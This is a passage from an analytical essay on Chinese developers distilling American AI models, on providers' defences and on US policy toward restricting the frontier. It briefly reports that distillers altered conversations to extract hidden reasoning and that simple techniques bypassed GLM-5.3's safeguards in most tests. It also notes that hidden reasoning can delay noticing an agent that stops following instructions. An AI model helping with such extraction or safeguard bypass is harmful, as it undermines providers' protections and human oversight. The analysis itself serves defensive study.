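Published research and imitation of methods also help open-weight developers catch up. According to Epoch AI's essay, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using much less computing power. Such copying has limits, because a developer that learns of a new method still has to run its own training, which might take three months, and American developers can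 read Chinese papers too. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves, even with access to rivals' methods and their models' answers.

Labour is cheaper in China. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers, they found teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, concentrating on a single model. Lambert is coming to think that Chinese developers get more from each dollar, and one Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. These advantages don't require Chinese researchers to be better than American ones, an idea that Mowshowitz considered and rejected. Epoch AI's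 essay also expresses doubt that developers with less computing power find new methods faster. Talent and low costs help explain how the followers stay close, but both changed too slowly to explain much of the narrowing of the gap in 2026.

The delays of autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between the effects of distillation and chips, because American companies and officials restricted access to both. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, about a month late. The same person said that new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot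 expected that losing all its overseas computing power could double the time between its major models, from six months to a year or more.

These are forecasts from anonymous insiders, and losing all overseas chips is more extreme than losing some access to Claude and GPT. Still, the forecasts suggest that the developers need chips more than any one teacher model. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models about three or four times as large because of a new design. But the developers clearly value distillation. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin (2026) reported from the same Reuters story that Moonshot started distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said that the safeguards had slowed its work.

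## Whether closed models can be closed to distillers

Moonshot's switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests that the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic had some effect, but also that they shifted distillation to other providers. A provider can make its model much less useful to distillers, mainly by keeping the model's reasoning hidden. But any useful answers it sells can also be used as training data, and some defences make the model worse for honest customers.

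### Identity and regional checks

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers have undercut this ban by using false accounts. When Anthropic closed such accounts, the resellers replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend that providers verify API customers' identities as banks do, especially those of bulk buyers. They also suggest suing the resellers, since courts may have jurisdiction over some of them even if they have none over the Chinese developers.

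Identity checks make each false account more expensive, but the extra cost may be small for a large developer. If stricter checks had added $100 to the price of each of the almost 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter, the operators would have paid about $2.5 million more, or about 9 cents per exchange. Honest customers would also have to submit documents and wait for approval, which is a bigger obstacle for a student or a two-person company than for a large firm. A provider that has verified a customer's identity still doesn't know how the customer will use the answers.

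### Detecting extraction

Providers also screen requests for distillation. Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on its main models that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24, 2026, it has charged for the blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting.

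Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would block 1,000 of every million honest requests. Claude Fable 5 has a milder response than blocking. When its classifiers flag a request as distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the customer is told, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Detection works best against large campaigns with repetitive prompts. A request to fix a bug or grade an essay looks the same whether or not the customer plans to train on the answer, and resellers mix distillation requests with other customers' ordinary ones. A small campaign would be harder to notice, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 reasoning traces to get a large gain.

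Distillers pay for what they use, so Anthropic also loses money by turning them away. It says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for Sonnet's output, each trillion would be worth $15 million. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps that income, which may be one reason defences differ so much between companies.

### Hiding the reasoning

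Anthropic tested how much its hidden reasoning helps a distiller. A student model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. How much protection summarizing provides depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60 percent, for example, training on summaries still produced more than half of the gain from full reasoning. The result agrees with OpenAI's experiment on coding and defensive security work.

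Summaries don't protect a model's reasoning if customers can make the model reveal the original, as OpenAI's July case showed. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers often altered the earlier conversation to extract the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the conversation still matches the one that produced the block, and returns an error if it does not. Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and applies it to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

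Honest developers also edit conversations. Their software may shorten a long exchange to save money or change the tools available to an agent halfway through a task. They now have to rewrite that software or let the API discard the affected reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude uses.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more exact wording, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer *reasoning tokens*. Little can therefore be inferred from this figure about ordinary answers, and Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. A cut of that size can also leave a useful amount of data. If it applied to the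 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, more than the 1.2 million examples in the whole OpenThoughts 3 dataset.

OpenAI reported a larger improvement on a narrower test. According to O'Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 prompts, the number OpenAI saw in two days in July, would yield about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. But the test covers only attacks that OpenAI's staff thought to try, and distillers will look for others.

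O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an agent works unsupervised for hours, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, so hiding the reasoning can delay intervention. A summary may be enough to catch an obvious failure, but the customer has to trust the provider to leave nothing important out.

Even if a lab hides all of a model's reasoning, customers still see its answers. Allouah and colleagues point to work in which a separate model reconstructs detailed reasoning from summaries and final answers. A student model can also learn from the finished code and the commands that coding customers see.

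### Outputs that teach less

A provider could instead change the text itself so that a student learns less from it. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. Allouah and colleagues show that this defence and their own follow from one rule. If $p$ is the teacher's usual distribution over outputs $y$ to a prompt $x$, the provider samples from

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

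where $v$ is an estimate of how much a student would gain from training on the output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Antidistillation sampling estimates $v$ with a small stand-in for the student. It favours tokens that the teacher finds plausible but that would improve the stand-in little if it trained on them. The calculation is expensive because it depends on how training would change the stand-in's weights.

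Allouah and colleagues' cheaper method, Product-of-Experts, assumes that a student learns most from text that the teacher considers much likelier than the stand-in does. With $s$ for the stand-in's probabilities, the rule becomes

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, s(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

In the milk example, the teacher gave "cup" 95.0 percent, "bowl" 4.7 percent and "violin" 0.2 percent. Suppose the stand-in gives them 60, 20 and 20 percent. With $\lambda$ at 0.65, the value used in one of the experiments, the defended teacher writes "cup" 81 percent of the time, "bowl" 14 percent and "violin" 5 percent. The text now reveals less about the teacher's original probabilities, but an honest customer gets "violin" about twenty times as often.

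Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on their 3-billion-parameter student, with the small open-weight model as its teacher. A passive student trained on all the traces equally. An adaptive student gave more weight to traces that seemed useful for the task, without asking the teacher for anything more. The table gives accuracy in percent and the time the teacher took to write its answers:

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Teacher's time |
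|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling seems to work well against the passive student on GSM8K, lowering the student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. Against the adaptive student, both scores fall by about 5 points. Product-of-Experts does slightly better, lowering the student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by just under 6. Few companies would sell a model that was 5 points worse and took up to three times as long to answer just to get so little protection. Real distillers could also do more than reweight the traces, such as choosing better prompts,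 so Allouah and colleagues treat the adaptive result as a lower bound on what leaks.

The defences also damage the model's explanations. One trace with little teaching value begins with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. A language model rated traces from Product-of-Experts easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling. No comparable figures exist for a frontier model doing long coding tasks, where changing the output would mean changing code that customers intend to run.

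Anthropic briefly tried a similar approach in a commercial product. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, a change it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). These hidden safeguards were separate from those against distillation, which customers could see. Anthropic soon apologised, explaining that it had hidden the safeguards because outsiders can probe visible ones, so visible ones take longer to make robust. A provider that secretly degrades answers for distillers would face the same complaint from honest customers it mistook for distillers.

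### Marks that reveal later training

A watermark lets a provider detect distillation afterwards. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one for language models in 2023. A secret rule splits the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. A student trained on enough marked text may pick up a faint version of this preference, which the provider can look for in the student's writing.

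If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and $g$ of $n$ tokens in the student's text are favoured ones, the evidence of marking is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are favoured, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries. The text would look ordinary, with 52 percent favoured tokens instead of 50. In 2026, Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a version designed for distillation.

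A mark could help settle whether an accused developer trained on a closed model's output, which account records cannot do. But it would not show how the developer got the text. Customers post Claude's answers online, so a developer that only collected web pages might also end up with a marked model, just as DeepSeek-V3 could have learned from the web to call itself ChatGPT. A mark also would not show how much the developer gained from the text.

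### NSTM-4 and information sharing

In the April 2026 memo (NSTM-4), Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised that the government would share intelligence about distillation with American developers, help them coordinate with each other, and work with them on best practices. He also promised that it would "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

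In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) found these steps reasonable but doubted they would stop developers with so much to gain. He was most disappointed that the memo omitted export controls on chips, which he considers the strongest tool the United States has. He suspected the White House left them out to avoid a quarrel shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing.

Sharing information helps developers because a reseller that loses its Claude accounts may be using the same payment cards or servers at OpenAI. Developers can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, but they worry that sharing with competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably accept narrow sharing about security, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government gives clear guidance. It recommends a joint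 statement like the one from 2014, in which the antitrust agencies assured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

### The bill in Congress and sanctions

The main bill against distillation is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A second, milder bill from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

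H.R. 8283 would give the government 180 days to identify foreign developers that had carried out "model extraction attacks" and the account networks that helped them. The government would publish their names and report to Congress every year for three years. The reports would also have to cover how much distillation contributes to each developer's work, which could supply the evidence missing from the dispute, if the government can get it.

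Officials would then decide whether to put the named companies on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to listed companies, and the government usually refuses it. The president could also freeze the companies' assets but would not have to. Just Security favours this discretion because it lets the government offer to withhold penalties if a company stops.

Z.ai's case suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List does not by itself stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in June and July 2026. Listing mainly restricts a developer's supply of chips and other technology, and opening a false account with an AI provider is already against the rules. Listing may still deter developers that have more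 to lose. Freezing assets would be harsher but could also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had put no developer on the list for distillation. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, had suggested that the companies' own defences made government action less urgent. The Senate's draft defence budget law would instead ban the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. That wording would probably cover Cursor's Composer 2.5 and perhaps Thinking Machines' Inkling, since both drew on Kimi K2.5.

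### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say these measures protect the companies that lobbied for them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and others saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Techdirt (2026) compared the case against Chinese AI to the government's earlier case against TikTok.

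This criticism is strongest against limits on open-weight models themselves, which the administration was considering in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, a position it could hold sincerely while also profiting from it.

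Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that the provider can rewrite at any time, and Anthropic's explanation of its terms is inconsistent about whether a customer may train a summariser. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes similar objections and some remedies. Congress could limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence against each company it names, and explicitly protect open-source work and safety research.

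With those changes, the bill would be hard to describe as protection for incumbents, because honest researchers don't need thousands of false identities. Its penalties target foreign companies anyway. The providers' own defences, such as hidden reasoning and stricter checks on new accounts, are more likely than those penalties to affect American researchers and small developers. The providers respond that a distilled model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raises the same concern. This is a good reason to block large-scale extraction of a model's hacking skills, but a much weaker reason to stop a university from training a small model on Claude's answers to mathematics problems.

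### Teaching data that access rules cannot reach

Closing every suspicious account would not affect text that distillers already have, including conversations they bought from resellers. This text becomes less useful as frontier models improve, but distillers can still use it to train skills the older models had. Anthropic has restricted the reuse of encrypted blocks of reasoning from several of its newest models. Only the account that received a block, or a linked account, can use it again, so saved blocks are much less useful to a distiller once Anthropic closes the account.

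Distillers can also find closed models' outputs on the open web, because customers publish many of the answers they buy. DeepSeek says this is how OpenAI's text got into V3's pretraining data. Such text is unsorted and usually lacks the model's reasoning, so it is worse than a purpose-made dataset. But it is free, and the supply grows with every popular new model as people publish text and code written with its help.

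Open-weight models are better teachers than the web and, because their reasoning and probabilities are visible, in some respects better than closed models. Just Security cites research on the Chinese industry which found that abilities a few laboratories took from American models also spread to others through open-weight releases and published techniques, which sanctions on particular companies cannot easily reach. A provider therefore gains little by blocking most distillers if one that gets through publishes the weights of its own model.

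A developer can also use its current model to help train its next one, as DeepSeek did when it used R1-Zero and V3 to train R1. If the current model learned something from Claude, the developer can pass it on to the next model without sending Anthropic another request.

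## What followers would lose if the frontier were restricted

Even if developers block distillers, they will keep releasing better models that someone could copy. Governments and developers could also restrict the frontier itself, by stopping the training of better models or by keeping them from most customers. Many people who favour this want more time for safety research, and the usual objection is that China would overtake the United States in the meantime. One reply, the starvation argument, is that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, makes this argument.

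*America First*, a newsletter essay from the same period, points out a seeming contradiction in the views of some of the people who fear that China would overtake a slower America, because they also claim that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If Chinese models can advance only as fast as the models they learn from, slowing the American ones might slow everyone without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and admits that the evidence is mostly a few interesting tweets.

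### The premises

Restricting the frontier would slow followers substantially only if much of their progress depends on it. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag matters less than what the lag would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese AI ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning staff and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. Some of the US-derived part would survive a halt at the frontier, since smuggled chips, for example, would work just as well after American developers stopped training.

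The history of the lag is consistent with followers depending on the frontier, but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Chinese models may have kept up with an accelerating frontier because they draw on it, but two groups that buy more chips every year and read the same papers would also stay a fairly steady distance apart.

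The restriction also has to cut off the outputs and models that followers learn from. Followers have stored outputs and other teacher models, and if the restriction covers only one American company, its competitors can still sell access to their models.

For a restriction to hold followers back, they must also be unable to replace what they lose. Beren thinks they could replace it, because China has plenty of experts who could write training examples. Its developers prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Kevin Xu reported on his blog Interconnected that China has no real counterpart to American data firms such as Scale and Surge, and that one team he met had tried Chinese vendors and found their work poor. He still expects such an industry to appear once developers want to pay for it, since it needs little capital or technology compared with making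 advanced chips. If Beren and Xu are right, followers would mostly lose money and some months hiring and training experts.

Finally, the leader needs enough time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. It adds that American companies could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei supports slowing down but calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

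### Four restrictions

Followers get three things from a frontier model. They get outputs to train on, techniques to copy, and proof that something works. Epoch AI compares the value of proof to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and put their effort into reproducing it. What followers would lose depends on the restriction:

| Restriction | Better outputs to train on | New proof that something works | New techniques to copy |
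|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains better models | None | Little | Some, from other research |
| Developers train better models but don't release them | None | Whatever they announce or leak | Some, from papers, leaks and departing staff |
| Developers release them to vetted users only | Very few | Yes | Somewhat more, from users' reports |
| Developers cut off distillers alone | Fewer, with less reasoning | Yes | Nearly as many as before |

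A halt in training would leave the current models on sale. In the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, so the models that followers already distil from might become cheaper or easier to use. A milder version would require companies to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research. They would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, to discourage them from passing off ordinary model development as safety work. Followers could read the published research, so they might have more techniques to copy even though they would have fewer new models to distil.

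If developers train better models without releasing them, the frontier keeps moving but followers can't distil the new models. *America First* sees this as a way to slow the public spread of new abilities while preserving the American lead. The blogger ignacyr (2026), in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, suggests that companies may withhold models without any government order, because each release helps their competitors. He also worries that outside auditors could no longer examine the most capable models. Another AI Futures Project proposal would have the opposite effect, by making developers wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. The public, including followers, would then probably get new models before the developers could use them in their own research.

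Releasing a model only to vetted users keeps nearly all its outputs away from distillers, unless one of them gets hold of a vetted account. It does much less to hide what is possible, because the developer usually announces the model's abilities and users report what they did with it.

The leader loses least by cutting off only distillers, because honest customers keep access to the model. Anthropic included this step in the better of its two scenarios for 2028, in which the US also tightens chip controls and keeps its lead. In the worse scenario, the US fails to act on chips and China catches up. The comparison can't show how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation and how much from chip controls.

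### An illustrative growth model

A small model makes it easier to compare the restrictions. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Let $A$ be the follower's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and let $G$ be the frontier's lead over it in points. The follower's ability grows at

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g + kG$$

points a year. Here $g$ is the progress it would make alone, and $k$ is how much it gains each year from every point of the frontier's lead, through outputs, proof and techniques together. If the frontier grows at $f$ points a year, the lead settles where the two grow equally fast, at

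$$G^* = \frac{f-g}{k}$$

If the frontier grows 14 points a year, close to its recent pace, a fairly independent follower with $g = 9$ and $k = 1$ would trail it by a steady 5 points, and so would a dependent one with $g = 4$ and $k = 2$. The independent follower makes 9 of its 14 points a year by itself, and the dependent one only 4. As long as nobody restricts the frontier, their scores look the same, so an observer can't tell from a chart of the lag which kind of follower the Chinese developers are.

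Suppose the frontier now freezes but its models stay on sale. The follower draws level after

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{kG}{g}\right)$$

years, which is about 5 months for the independent follower and 7.5 months for the dependent one. After that it has nothing left to copy and grows at 9 or 4 points a year. The table shows where each follower would stand one year after each restriction began. A negative lead means that the follower is ahead.

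| Situation | Independent follower's gain | Frontier's lead | Dependent follower's gain | Frontier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 14 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Frontier frozen, models on sale | 10 | −5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Frontier frozen, teacher cut off | 9 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| Frontier advancing, teacher cut off | 9 | 10 | 4 | 15 |

Freezing the frontier slows the follower only a little at first, because most of the lead is still there to learn from. The full slowdown comes only after the follower has caught up, and its size depends on $g$. Cutting off the teacher ($k = 0$) slows the follower at once, and if the frontier keeps advancing, the lead widens by 5 or 10 points a year. People who want to slow AI everywhere should therefore prefer a different restriction from people who want to preserve the American lead.

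No real restriction would bring $k$ to zero, because followers would still read papers and see what American products can do. But halving $k$ would eventually double the steady lead to 10 points for either follower, although after one year the lead would be only about 7 points for the independent follower and 8 for the dependent one.

The model leaves out a lot. Real abilities arrive in jumps, a supply of new chips would raise $g$, and anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would close the whole gap in a day. The model also treats all abilities as one number, although followers may need a teacher for long office projects and hardly need one for mathematics.

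### How fast followers could go alone

Two published estimates give a rough idea of $g$. One is the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take a year. If the lead is six months, the middle of its range, the gap is 7 points at the frontier's pace. For the follower to need a year to close that gap while the old models stay on sale, $g$ would have to be just under 3 points a year. It would be about 1 point a year if the lead were four months, and about 6 if it were eight.

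Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) provides the other estimate. He estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, he thinks the American laboratory's advantage might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If ECI scores rose in proportion to research speed, a Chinese developer working alone would gain about 7 points a year. Neither estimate was meant for this purpose, and together they are consistent with followers being either dependent on the frontier or fairly independent of it.

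The model also assumes that a follower can pass a frozen frontier without slowing down further. Mowshowitz thinks moving from follower to leader is "a big leap". If so, followers could need a long time to become leaders even during an American pause. A leader has to decide which unproven idea to spend a three-month training run on, and a follower has seldom had to do that. Epoch AI argues that copying techniques and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a developer catch up, and that only its own innovations give it a chance to overtake. It adds that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power.

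Dependence on distillation might keep $g$ low. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 in 2024 warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced providers, according to the Reuters review in AsiaOne. Xu once suggested to Lambert that a country trying to keep a competitor behind might benefit from allowing some distillation. If so, losing access to the teacher model could hurt followers for a year or two and then leave them stronger, because they would have had to learn to do the work themselves. But Moonshot redesigned its model's architecture, and DeepSeek developed its own reinforcement learning, in the years when both were allegedly distilling American models. Distillation evidently hasn't stopped them from doing original research, so they may gain less from being forced into it.

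### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

The best real test so far of restricting the frontier is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but did not release commercially. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic held it back because it thought the model was better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and feared severe consequences if access became wide. Anthropic gave access only to vetted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos.

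Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By October 6, the weights had been public for more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

On September 29 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the kind that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build attacks from known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On 100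 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. Differences this small could be due to chance. The previous model, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the 100 tasks.

Withholding Mythos Preview did not visibly lengthen the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a model on general sale that had come out four months earlier. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Z.ai could not buy, four months after Mythos Preview was announced, or nearly five months counting to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The comparison is rough because CAISI and Anthropic used different tests and both lags concern one developer and one skill. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* also cautions that GLM-5.3's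 progress was narrow and did not put Z.ai ahead of American companies in general.

Z.ai may have found a substitute teacher model. Claude Fable 5 is an obvious candidate because it came out in early June, 37 days before Kimi K3 by ignacyr's count and about two months before GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used Claude heavily that summer. But Fable refuses many hacking requests, which makes it a poor teacher of hacking, and no public evidence shows that Z.ai used it for that purpose. Anthropic's account suggests that Z.ai instead used another American company's best model as the teacher and Claude as the grader. Fable or other Claude models could still have helped indirectly by improving general programming skill, which hacking depends on.

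Z.ai could also have made much of the gain without a teacher model. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement in the two months between them came from post-training. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked. The announcement of Mythos Preview may also have helped by showing that training a language model to build complete attacks was possible and worth the effort.

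The case is therefore evidence that withholding one model does not stop followers from progressing, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if they lost every frontier teacher model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a comparable jump in hacking ability in April, and ordinary Claude models were commercially available throughout.

The restriction did have a benefit that did not depend on holding followers back. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could download a similar model. According to Blanco, as of early October Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

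### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff away from teams that advance the frontier and that its current models stay on sale. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones.

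Followers would lose almost nothing from the training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, two or three days of progress is about a tenth of a point. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

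Even a complete six-week freeze would reveal little about how dependent the followers are. In the growth model, it would cut the frontier's lead over both the independent and the dependent follower from 5 points to about 3.5, because both initially grow at 14 points a year. Their results would diverge only in the following months.

A short delay is also unlikely to cost the US its lead. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American companies could slow down for a month without losing it. According to a reply to his post, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scores 162 on the ECI, a level that an OpenAI model first passed on April 23. A month is a sixth of that six-month gap. Amodei still considers six weeks "very substantial", reasoning that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted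 in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lifland's main objection is that a lead of this size is too short. He thinks that reducing the risk from superintelligent AI to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the US would need an agreement with China to get that much time. If the starvation argument is right, an American slowdown might last somewhat longer before China drew level, but the US would still need the agreement.

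The release pause could set followers back more than the training delay, because they can't distil a model that nobody outside Anthropic can use. But Claude Fable 5.2 remains on sale, and OpenAI and Google have not joined the pause. If the pause lasts, the first signs of an effect might appear in the Chinese models of 2027. Those signs will be hard to interpret, because the new American limits on renting chips abroad affect many of the same developers at the same time.

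## What followers would gain if the frontier were restricted

Restricting frontier models would also turn away customers, which could help followers. According to the displacement argument, these customers would move to open-weight models, and their money, or the investment they attract, would pay for more computing power and staff, so followers would progress faster by their own efforts. Each of these steps could fail, and for Chinese developers the most doubtful is turning money into computing power.

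### Where the customers would go

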